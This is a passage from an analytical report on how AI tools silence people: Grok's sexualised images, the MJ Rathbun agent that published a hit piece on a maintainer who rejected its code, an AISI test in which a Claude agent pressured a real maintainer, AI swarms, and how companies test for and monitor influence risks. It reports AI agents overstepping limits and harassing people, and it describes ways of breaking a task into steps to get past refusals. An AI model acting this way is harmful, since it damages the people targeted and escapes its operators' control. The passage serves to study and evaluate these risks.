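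Both videos circulated without any sign of where they came from, so neither case proves that an image everyone knows to be fake will silence its target. Many of the Grok pictures appeared below the requests that produced them, but nobody seems to have recorded whether the women then posted less. The argument that a fake can silence someone without being believed is therefore better supported by its logic, and by Ayyub's reaction to a video she knew was fake, than by any measurement.

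### Testimony and measurement

Most of the evidence that these images drive women out of public life is testimony. Studies that follow women's posting, candidacies or public work before and after an image appears are hard to find. The UN Women survey gave no separate self-censorship figures for the 6% who reported deepfakes or manipulated images.

*Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a British survey, found that women were 127% more likely than men to say they feared becoming targets of deepfake pornography. The gap was smaller for deepfake scams, at 78%. This is good evidence that the fear is widespread and gendered, but it does not show that the fear changes what women do.

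Interviews show some of the ways an image can remove someone from public life. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) describes Riya, a 23-year-old student who was active in several voluntary organisations. After other students circulated explicit images with her face on them, people pressured her to resign from every organisation, and her mother told her to leave the university. Riya was silenced mostly by other people's reactions. The chilling effect came afterwards, when she did not go to the police, partly because she feared press attention and retaliation.

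Grok's refusals could provide a better test. Researchers could compare women whose photographs Grok altered with women for whom it refused a similar request, counting both groups' posts in the 100 days before and after the request. Both groups would have attracted the same kind of hostile attention, which would remove much of the problem that disputes cause in the Wikipedia data. Some bias would remain, because Grok presumably refused the more extreme requests more often. The researchers would also need data, and X declined Fontana and colleagues' request for access under the EU's Digital Services Act.

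### Abuse without a political aim

One could object that this is sexual abuse and does not belong in a study of influence. Most people who used Grok this way do not appear to have had political aims. In Fontana and colleagues' data, 81% of the people pictured appeared to be women, but only about 5% were politicians, and roughly a quarter were private individuals. The role shares are rough because the software that assigned them was right only 52% of the time. Donald Trump and Elon Musk were among the most frequent named targets.

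The objection is right about purpose, since thousands of strangers making pictures for their own amusement have no client or common plan and so are not an influence operation. It would also be wrong to judge the seriousness of the abuse by the victim's place in public life, because Riya was harmed as much as a minister would have been.

But the harm to public debate is the same whatever the attacker's motive. If a councillor stops speaking about policing because a bored stranger keeps making fake nude images of her, her constituents lose her views on it just as they would if a rival party had paid for the images. The motive is also often impossible to establish. The timing of the attacks on Ayyub and Hunter suggests a political one, but no one has publicly identified who made either video, so a threat model that counted only proven political attacks would leave out both.

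A perpetrator's purpose still helps predict what they will do next. Someone with a political aim is more likely to act before an election and continue until the target gives up, while someone seeking amusement may move on when the tool stops working. It makes sense to count the Grok images as a possible cause of chilling effects, but not as influence operations.

### Regulators and courts

Governments are mostly treating the Grok images as sexual abuse or as a breach of consumer law. The Digital Services Act could go further, because it also requires very large platforms to assess risks to free expression, public debate and elections. The European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Act in early 2026 and had not reached a decision by 3 December. Vergnolle points out that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok.

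Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened its own investigation into X on 12 January. By October it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not issued provisional findings (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" took effect on 2 December. The next day, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible. Faisal describes the ban as covering realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Bikini pictures, which made up much of the abuse in January, may fall outside that wording.

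In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued X, xAI and their parent company SpaceX over Grok's image generation on 23 November. Both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was unlawful (Popular AI, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, 2026). X's safety team replied that users had deliberately got around the protections. New Mexico has sued Musk personally (MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, 2026). Minnesota banned nudification services from 1 August, and xAI failed to block the law (TechSpot, *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, 2026).

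xAI has gone to court too. It sued one of its users in July, arguing that he should cover the cost of lawsuits that his victims bring against the company. Masnick (2026), on the news site Techdirt, quotes its claim to have suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026. It also countersued Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who had taken it to court over sexualised images of herself, according to Futurism (2026). Whatever the merits of the countersuit, other women who are thinking of suing now have to allow for the cost of defending one.

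Evidence that the law reduces this abuse is weak so far. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three forums around the time Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which made sharing such images a federal crime, and the largest deepfake pornography site shut down. They compared the forums' deepfake sections with their other pornographic sections, and found that sharing and requests for deepfakes rose. Users of the closed site may simply have moved to the forums, so the total could have fallen. Platforms' enforcement has also depended on how a victim frames the complaint. In an earlier audit that Fontana and colleagues cite, X quickly removed the images that researchers reported as copyright infringement, but after three weeks it had removed none of those they reported as non-consensual nudity.

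## AI agents that attack a person by name

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it search the web, run programs and publish pages without a person approving each step. It needs less direction than Grok, which someone had to ask for each of its sexualised images. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The agent's anonymous operator denies asking for the attack.

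### The rejected code

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python. It has about 130 million downloads a month, he writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026). AI tools had produced a surge of poor contributions, so the maintainers required every submission to involve a human who understood the code.

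The agent proposed replacing one function with a faster one in three places. By its own measurements, this cut the running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 millionths of a second. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and left it for beginners to practice on, although writing it up took him longer than making the change would have. He closed the agent's request because the task was meant for humans.

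The agent described what it did next in a blog post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It searched Shambaugh's record on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, and found that the project had accepted at least seven of his speed improvements, including one of 25%. It then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy and prejudice, and linked to it under the rejected request. By its own account, the agent took two hours from submitting the code to publishing the attack.

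The attack claimed that Shambaugh felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh says it presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the web to argue that he was "better than this". *Two Hours of War* called the attack a "counterattack" and listed "Research is weaponizable" as a lesson. The agent later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

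The maintainers later decided that the speed-up depended too much on the machine to be worth adding. Shambaugh explained in a follow-up post that they would not have accepted the code anyway.

### How the operator set up the agent

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. They said they had wanted to see whether an AI agent could contribute to scientific software, and called this a "social experiment". The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

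By the operator's account, which Shambaugh quotes, the agent had instructions to find and fix bugs, check GitHub for replies and blog often about its work. The operator supervised it with messages of five to ten words. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, they told it to "act more professional".

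OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file called SOUL.md. The operator's version described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not "stand down" when it was right. It also included the line "Don't be an asshole". The file contained no instructions to be malicious and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards. The agent could also edit the file, and the operator said they did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

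The operator apologized conditionally: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize" (quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*). The operator did not explain why they left the agent running for six days after the attack.

### Who decided on the attack

Shambaugh used a method sent in by a reader to plot the account's public activity on GitHub, and found that it was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published the attack eight hours into that stretch. A person would have had to sleep, so this is strong evidence that software was running the account. The speed of the research and the invented details also suggest that an AI wrote the post.

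None of this shows who decided to attack Shambaugh, because the operator could have sent the agent a one-line instruction at any time during those eight hours. On 12 February, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reasonably guessed that the agent was autonomous enough to have answered the rejection with a link to its attack, but an agent following an order would have posted the same link.

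The claim that nobody gave such an order rests on the operator's word. The operator has a reason to play down their part, and Shambaugh has no record of the messages between the operator and the agent. One sentence of the operator's account reads "I did tell it what to say", presumably with a "not" missing. The agent published a nearly identical copy of SOUL.md, but this is weak confirmation because the operator could also post to the agent's blog. The agent's own comments are even weaker evidence. In one it wrote that its operator had not told it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the attack, but it also said that it had deployed itself.

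Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. He supports the first explanation by noting that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll. But the operator stayed silent for six days and may have wanted attention, which counts against that explanation. One reader also thought the attack did not match the tone of the rest of the blog and suspected that a human was playing a role.

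Shambaugh thinks the exact degree of autonomy makes little difference to the targets of such attacks. But it matters for prevention. If the operator ordered the attack, it was ordinary harassment with a new tool, and the threat of a lawsuit might deter the next person. If the agent acted alone, people who intend no harm can cause such attacks through neglect, and a rule against using AI to harass people would not prevent those attacks.

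### Cost and accountability

The attack did not get the code accepted or silence Shambaugh. He published four posts about it, reporters covered the story, and he received wide support. The attack succeeded most clearly at persuading readers. By his informal count, about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to the agent's post. People who read his account or the full discussion on GitHub were less likely to take the agent's side.

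Shambaugh had unusual advantages. He recognised the author as an AI agent, so he knew the post did not come from an "obsessive human" who might hurt him. This lowered h, the term in the deterrence inequality for the harm he expected from speaking again. Someone who took the author for a stalker would have had more to fear from answering. Shambaugh had also already removed his personal details from the databases of companies that sell them, and he could spend hours on a reply that same day.

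Responding to the attack also harmed Shambaugh. He told his story "at tremendous cost to his privacy", according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. The technology site Ars Technica then published quotations from him that an AI had made up. Shambaugh also worries that software will read the attack without its context, for example if a future employer asks a chatbot to assess his job application.

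Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh presents this as an example of accountability working, since readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to lose. The agent's operator was anonymous, so they had no reputation at stake. The account has stopped posting, but the operator could start again under another name.

Shambaugh wants rules that identify AI agents and make their operators traceable and liable. Such rules would make attacks riskier for people like this operator, though they would do little to deter a foreign police force. They could also endanger dissidents if platforms enforced them by making every user prove their identity.

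The agent was trying to change Shambaugh's decision, not to stop him from speaking. There could still be a chilling effect on other maintainers if fear of the same treatment leads them to accept AI-written code they would rather refuse, or to stop reviewing. Nobody seems to have measured this. Researchers could compare how often maintainers rejected such code before and after the story broke, since GitHub keeps public records and the date is known. But OpenClaw was spreading at the same time, so the number and quality of submissions would have changed too. Maintainers who gave in to an agent would also be hard to find, because the only trace might be an accepted contribution.

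The best-documented later case is from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The agent invented online identities and used them to pressure a real software maintainer. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the maintainer refused to approve the agent's code, and the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off some safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

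There is weak testimony that automated abuse has driven a person offline. Under Shambaugh's last post, a reader signing as "Miss Kitty" wrote that a stalker had programmed 300 bots with the reader's personal information to send insults. The reader deleted a social media page, closed whole accounts, and complained of the "absurd amount of work" the bots caused. This is silencing, but exhaustion may have contributed as much as fear. Nobody has verified the story, and the reader did not say whether the bots used a language model.

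### From one agent to a swarm

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues consider what many agents could do together. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keep persistent identities and memories
- coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content
- adapt in real time to engagement and to people's responses
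- need little human oversight
- can work across several platforms.

MJ Rathbun had some of these features. It kept one identity, stored its memory in files and apparently ran with little supervision, but it was a single agent and did not coordinate its attack with others.

Schroeder and colleagues expect a swarm to tailor its abuse to the target and make it look like spontaneous public anger. The 2025 version of *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* adds that a swarm could attack the target's family. The target may give up before monitoring teams realise that the crowd is artificial.

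That delay matters because it could affect how much fear the target feels. Shambaugh knew from the start that he was dealing with a machine. A swarm would hide this from its target, who would have to decide whether to keep speaking while believing that thousands of real people were angry.

The projection is plausible, but Schroeder and colleagues describe no swarm that has driven anyone out of public life. People were also abused on a large scale before swarms, including Maria Ressa, a co-author of the article. Ressa's attackers had a political movement behind them, whereas one person could run a hundred agents. At MJ Rathbun's pace of one attack every two hours, those agents could publish 1,200 long attacks a day, against one person or 1,200. Swarms may therefore do more to increase the number of people who can harass someone on this scale than to increase the harm governments can already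 do. China's "cyber special operations", for instance, already had a large staff.

Schroeder and colleagues also worry more about false consensus, which they discuss first, than about harassment. A swarm spreads the same view through many communities and likes its own posts until the view seems to have majority support. People then change their opinions to match what they think others believe. The 2025 version calls this "the immediate effect" of a swarm and recommends that developers test models for persuasion before release, but it does not recommend a similar test for harassment.

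The *Science* article describes all its routes to harm as "conditional claims". They depend on platforms that reward coordinated posting and do little to check where posts come from. They would weaken if people moved to smaller communities or relied more on verified news outlets. Greater reliance on verified outlets could help the reporters a swarm attacks. Moving to smaller communities would protect people from abuse but leave fewer of them in public debate.

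Exposing a swarm could also do damage. Once people know that many accounts are fake, an attacker can dismiss a real critic as a bot. This is a form of silencing, but it isn't a chilling effect because the critic loses credibility without being frightened.

### Silence through a false majority

A swarm might also silence people without threatening anyone. In the 1970s, the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people fear isolation and watch which opinions are gaining ground. People who think they are in the minority speak up less. Their side then looks smaller than it is, so more of its supporters go quiet. Noelle-Neumann called this the spiral of silence. The spiral counts as a chilling effect when people hold back for fear of how others will treat them.

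Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, simulated the process on a computer. Each simulated person holds one of two opinions, never switches, and speaks only while their confidence is above a personal threshold. At every step, their confidence rises if most of the contacts who are speaking agree with them and falls if most disagree. Bots always speak.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the spiral starts. Suppose six of a woman's contacts are speaking, three on each side. Two bots join the other side, so the balance of opinion around the woman becomes

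(3 − 5) ÷ (3 + 5) = −0.25.

If each round changes the woman's confidence by a fifth of the balance, her confidence falls by 0.05 a round. She starts at 0.60 and speaks only above 0.50, so she stops after two rounds. One of her friends, who shares her opinion, had also seen three people speaking on each side. The friend now sees two against three, a balance of −0.2, and begins to lose confidence without having encountered a bot.

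In the full simulation, one opinion eventually dominates. Ross and colleagues found that in a highly polarised network, bots making up 2% to 4% of participants could be enough to make their side dominant in two out of three cases. If the two sides start out equal, each should win about half the time without bots, so the bots raise their side's chances only from about one half to two thirds.

The number of bots this requires depends on the size of the community. In an exile forum with 500 members, 2% to 4% is ten to twenty accounts, which one person could run. In a national debate among ten million people, it is 200,000 to 400,000, which a platform would be more likely to notice. The bots' positions in the network also matter. Even without bots, the best-connected participant determined which opinion won 60% to 70% of the time. An attacker might therefore achieve more by frightening that person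 into silence than by adding dozens of bots, though Ross and colleagues did not simulate this.

The result depends on several assumptions. The simulation places bots among people's contacts, but real propagandists struggle to find an audience, as the Russian campaign of 2016 did. It also assumes that people count a bot's opinion as they would a person's. Simulated people cannot block a bot or move to a private group, and they cannot become more determined when outnumbered, as some activists say they do. Surveys over several decades have found only a weak link between how much support people think their opinion has and how willing they are to express it.

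The simulation therefore shows only that a small number of bots could start a spiral of silence. Even in 2026, it is hard to find experiments that place people among AI-run accounts and record whether they stop posting. To run one, researchers could set up many discussion groups of 48 people, add two AI accounts to half of the groups so that bots make up 4% of the accounts in each, and privately ask everyone's opinion before and after the discussion. If the spiral works as Ross and colleagues assume, people who disagree with the bots should post less while their private answers stay the same.

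## How AI companies test models for influence risks before release

Large AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangers they test for before release and how capable a model must be before they add safeguards or withhold it. OpenAI has dropped persuasion from its main framework, while Google DeepMind has added a version of it to its own. Neither company has a threshold for a model's ability to silence people.

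### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, a 2023 beta, tracked persuasion as a risk. At the highest level, "Critical", a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, removed persuasion and kept three other categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of these, OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards have made the risk small enough.

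To be tracked, a risk must meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the model to severe harm.
- Tests can measure abilities that closely track that harm.
- The harm is severe, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- The harm is "net new", so nobody could have caused it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021.
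- People feel the harm at once, or nobody can remedy it.

OpenAI says that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but does not say which criteria they fail. Severity is the most likely, because the harm from even a stolen election is hard to measure in deaths or dollars. OpenAI also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It now handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

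One critic told Fortune (2025) that the downgrade was a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought terms of service could deal with malicious persuasion, and added that the risk is vaguer than that of a chemical attack and hard to test before release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that society has to do part of the work but says OpenAI should still track the risk. Results published later in 2025 showed that a chatbot can shift a stranger's opinion by nine points in nine minutes. This supports the critics on one point, since such a chatbot is hard to dismiss as something that existed in 2021, but it does not settle whether the harm is severe.

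The category has since returned in a weaker form. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with European and Californian rules, lists "harmful manipulation" beside weapons, hacking and loss of control. It defines this as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. Harmful manipulation is the only one of the four risks without tiers that describe what a more dangerous model could do. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release is often a better answer than testing before it.

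When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it sometimes treats the model as though it had. This is one of the company's better practices, but it can't be applied without tiers. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Its reasons concerned hacking and the control of its own models, and it did not mention persuasion.

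### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Under the current wording in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if, by talking with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if this would reasonably lead to additional harm "at severe scale". A footnote defines "additional" as compared with a world without generative AI.

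The company labels this threshold exploratory too, because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of the model, reasoning that manipulation causes harm slowly enough for society to defend itself. That reasoning is plausible for a propaganda campaign, which opponents have months to answer, but less so when a reporter has to decide this week whether to publish.

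In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower threshold, the "tracked capability level", for significant but not severe harm. So far it has set these levels for weapons and for models that might escape human control, and it says it may add others. A lower level would suit harassment better than the existing one, because an attack on one person can do a great deal of damage without approaching a catastrophe.

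### Anthropic and the European code

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has focused on weapons and on AI that automates research or sabotages its developers. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic mentioned highly persuasive models but made no commitments about them because, it said, nobody yet understood this ability well enough. Harassment and influence operations fall under Anthropic's usage policy, the rules that customers accept.

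The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than the companies had on their own. Signatories must assess their most advanced models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed. Anthropic therefore has to assess manipulation for the European market, regardless of what its own scaling policy covers.

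### Hundreds of messages to one reporter

Suppose a user asks a model for several hundred hostile messages to a named reporter, all worded differently so they seem to come from different people. The table shows how each document would probably classify the request.

| Document | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Not a severe risk | Persuasion is not tracked, and the harm is far below thousands of deaths or injuries |
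| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Probably not a severe risk | It might be part of a campaign to manipulate public opinion, but one frightened reporter is a long way from the framework's examples of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Not a severe risk | The reporter is not talking with the model, and the harm is not at severe scale |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Not a severe risk | It has had no threshold for this |
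| EU code of practice | Probably not a severe risk | A reporter is not a large population and rarely a high-stakes decision-maker |
| The three companies' usage policies | Ordinary violation | All three ban harassment |

So the companies forbid the request, but none of their frameworks would make them measure how well a new model could carry it out.

The size of the harm is only part of the explanation. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns people whose beliefs change after they interact with the model, but a harassed reporter never interacts with it and may not change their opinions.

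The EU definition fits intimidation better than the others because it includes distorted behaviour and personalised targeting. If the same user targeted a judge or a finance minister, a lawyer could argue that the request met the definition. Under the code, companies should also look for further risks to society as a whole and to fundamental rights, which include free expression. A company concerned about silencing could add it to its own assessment without waiting for the code to change.

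An agent that attacks someone on its own initiative raises a different problem. OpenAI counts it as loss of control when a model does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The post in which the agent MJ Rathbun publicly shamed Scott Shambaugh over rejected code was none of these, unless extortion is defined broadly enough to include public shaming.

### What companies measure now

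While OpenAI still tracked persuasion, it tested models on arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human raters compared the models' replies with human-written ones. In the o3-mini system card (the safety report released with the model) from January 2025, OpenAI placed several of its models between the 80th and 90th percentile, meaning that a model's reply had roughly an 80% to 90% chance of being rated more persuasive than a random human reply. The raters judged how persuasive a reply seemed, which tends to exaggerate how much people actually change their opinions.

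Google DeepMind's test is closer to the experiments on chatbots and opinion. A company representative told Axios that the new tests would involve human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In the procedure Google DeepMind (2026) describes, researchers first measure each participant's attitude, then randomly assign participants to a comparison group without AI, an explicitly steered model, or a less explicitly steered one. Afterwards they measure the attitude again, give participants a chance to act on it, and debrief them. The researchers look at efficacy (whether the manipulation works) and propensity (how readily the model attempts it).

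Propensity tests would carry over well to harassment because they measure what the model is inclined to do. Efficacy tests measure the effect on the chatbot's user rather than on the person being harassed, so they would not carry over well.

Companies mostly test for harassment in a separate part of the process, when they check whether models follow their usage policies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these checks for a current model. OpenAI collects difficult conversations based on real use and calculates the "safe completion rate", the share in which the model's response and actions stay within policy. It chooses cases that earlier models handled badly, so the failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. It also switches off the other safeguards used in ChatGPT. Harassment was one of the categories in OpenAI's system cards for the GPT-5 series.

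A safe completion rate shows how often a model gives unacceptable help, but not how useful that help is to a harasser. It would count a rude paragraph that anyone could have written as one failure, the same as three hundred messages that each mention something the target said last week.

Some of the other tests of Astra would be more useful if OpenAI extended them to harassment. In one, about self-harm and violence, typically no single message reveals the user's intent, so the model has to infer it from the conversation. In another, OpenAI examines what the model does when it has access to outside services, as well as what it tells the user. A harassment campaign against a reporter is likely to combine both difficulties, because a user can ask for one stern letter at a time and have an agent send them.

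A third test sets automated attackers on the model. They try to talk it out of its refusals and change their approach as it answers. The model passes only if it holds out on every attempt. This is a much harder standard than an average. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it refuses twenty attempts in a row is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

A harasser willing to try twenty times would therefore succeed about 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent. A model that has refused one wording may refuse similar ones, but a determined user also learns from each refusal. OpenAI's fixed set of such prompts for Astra covered biology, violence and cybersecurity, but not harassment.

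OpenAI's tests of whether Astra misbehaves without being asked to are more relevant to cases like Shambaugh's. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but OpenAI's own coding work is very different from the situation of an agent with a combative personality file and an open internet connection.

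Outside the companies, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) included harassment in *AgentHarm*, a benchmark of 110 malicious tasks in eleven categories. Each task requires the agent to use several simulated tools in the right order. The benchmark scores both refusals and how much of the task the agent completes, so an agent that agrees but does the task badly gets a low harm score. This is a better measure of how useful the agent would be to a harasser than a pass rate on single replies. But each task starts from one request and ends when the agent finishes, whereas real harassment can last for months.

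### What a test for silencing could measure

A better test could take place in a sealed copy of the internet with an invented reporter, who has a history of articles, a few social media accounts and some personal details spread across several sites. The seal matters because when the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access, the agent pressured a real software maintainer.

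The basic test would measure whether the model refuses the task as a whole. Testers would give it the same goal in many forms, stating it openly in some and splitting it into innocent-looking steps in others, and record how often the user ended up with a usable campaign. A model would fail if it refused every open request but wrote all three hundred of a campaign's letters when asked for them one at a time.

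Testers could measure how much a model helps by the labour it saves. Suppose a person needs four minutes to write a reporter a hostile message that doesn't resemble the others, so 300 messages take 20 hours. If the same person can produce them in one hour with the new model, it saves 19 hours. But if an existing open-weight model would already have cut the work to two hours, the new model saves only one more. Google DeepMind's comparison with a world without generative AI would give a saving of 19 hours. A company that wanted to show that its release changes little would prefer to report a saving of one hour. Testers should report both, since the first describes the danger that reporters face and the second describes what one company's release adds to it.

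Testers could measure personalisation by counting how many of the planted details the model finds and uses, and by asking raters how threatening each message would feel. The raters would need to be human, because automated scoring can miss a politely worded threat. The count should matter more in a test of threats than in a test of persuasion, because tailoring barely helps persuasion but may make threats much more frightening.

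Finally, the test could run for several simulated weeks, because a single conversation cannot show how persistently the agent pursues one target. The fictional reporter might block accounts, write that they are frightened, or stop posting. Testers would see whether the agent gets around the blocks, eases off when the reporter is distressed, and treats silence as success and moves on to a colleague.

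Testers would have to run each part of the test twice, once on a version of the model that almost never refuses and once on the ordinary version. The first run would show how dangerous the model could be to a reporter if someone got past its safeguards, and the second would show how hard it is to get past them. OpenAI uses the first kind of version to find out what a weapons expert could extract from a model.

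### Why nobody can test the effect directly

None of these measurements shows whether the reporter would stop writing. To find that out, researchers would have to threaten real people without telling them the threats were part of a study, because people who had agreed to receive fake threats would know they were not in danger. No ethics committee should approve such an experiment, since a debriefing could not undo a month of fear or restore a story that a frightened reporter had dropped. Persuasion is easier to study because a participant can consent to a conversation about tax policy and still be persuaded, and a debriefing can correct what the chatbot got wrong.

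Researchers have to rely on substitutes for a direct test of chilling effects. They can ask people to imagine a threat, as the Finnish study of university staff did, but people are poor judges of what they would do. They can ask journalists who have been harassed to compare a model's messages with ones that real harassers sent. These journalists would know what frightened them, but rereading the messages could hurt them, and those who quit the profession would be hard to recruit. Researchers can also give a random half of the reporters already under attack a filter for abusive messages, then compare how much the two groups publish. Only this experiment measures behaviour, but it is too slow to run before every release.

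The best plan is probably to run the slow studies occasionally and use them to check the quick ones. If the messages that experienced journalists rate as frightening are also the ones that reduce publishing when the filter lets them through, companies could use the ratings for each new model with some confidence. Until someone establishes that link, a test for silencing measures what a model can produce but not how it affects people. Such a test would probably not meet OpenAI's second criterion, that a test should closely track the harm.

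### Is a usage policy enough?

One argument for leaving harassment to usage policies is that frameworks such as OpenAI's are meant to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their severity, and a company that included every kind of abuse might handle pandemic risks less carefully. Usage policies also let a company act on what people do with a model. Whether three hundred letters are harassment or legitimate protest depends on who sends them and why, which a company can't learn from a test before release.

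The other main argument is that refusing achieves little when an attacker can switch to an open-weight model, as the teams that targeted Chinese dissidents reportedly did. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's frameworks both make some allowance for this. Google DeepMind considers whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already public when it decides what risk to accept. OpenAI is stricter, at least for the risks it tracks. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, but only if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

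I expect the argument from open models to be strongest for police units with their own servers and weakest for bored strangers or angry readers, who will use whatever is on their phones. People in the second group made most of Grok's images of women, and the number of images fell sharply once X restricted the tool.

The reply to the argument from severity is that harm may add up over many targets. The frameworks' thresholds are badly suited to noticing this. OpenAI's example of severe harm to property is a loss of $1 billion from one incident, so ten thousand separate campaigns would count as ten thousand small incidents. Adding them together would not help much either. If each campaign cost its target $20,000 in lost work and security, which is an invented figure, the total would be

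10,000 × $20,000 = $200 million.

Harassment would need ten million targets to cause $200 billion in losses, the low end of severe harm under the Preparedness Framework, so it will never qualify by this measure. But the measure leaves out the main loss, which falls on readers who no longer learn what their provincial government is doing, and no framework assigns that loss a dollar value.

The reply is weakest on how many people the attacks would silence. Ten thousand campaigns would silence a thousand people if one in ten succeeded, but only ten people if one in a thousand did. Studies of targets so far don't come close to establishing that rate for AI-written abuse, and many targets keep speaking out.

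Lower severity is a poor reason not to test for influence risks. OpenAI tested how Astra talks to teenagers in six categories, including eating disorders and age-restricted goods, each with its own evaluation, and published a comparison with the model's predecessor. None of those harms would kill thousands of people in one incident. The company tests for them because they are serious and its model could plausibly make them worse, and both reasons apply to a campaign against a reporter.

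## How AI companies monitor influence operations

OpenAI and Anthropic search the requests people make to their models for influence operations, ban the accounts behind them, and describe some of the cases in public threat reports. Both companies grade most of the operations on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation's content spreads. A low grade is good evidence that an operation persuaded few people, but weak evidence that it silenced nobody, because an attack can silence its target even if few other people see it.

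### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations who later joined OpenAI, designed the scale for investigators who need to compare operations that are still running (*The Breakout Scale*, 2020). Investigators can rarely measure an operation's effect directly, partly because they don't know what the operators want. For example, in May 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people on one side to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. The operators may have been pleased with the turnout or disappointed by the lack of violence.

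Investigators also cannot poll an audience before and after a campaign they have only just discovered. Nimmo therefore chose to track the spread of its content, which they can observe. An operation cannot change a community's beliefs or behaviour until its content reaches that community. The investigator finds where the operators first planted the content and looks for "breakouts", moments when real people spread it somewhere new.

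| Category | How far the content spreads | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | A Polish campaign produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes in 2017 and died within hours |
| Two | One platform with a breakout, or several platforms without one | The Chinese network Spamouflage posted on three platforms, but only its own accounts reacted |
| Three | Breakouts on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, before the mainstream press reported it |
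| Four | Mainstream media | The *Los Angeles Times* embedded tweets from two Russian accounts in an article |
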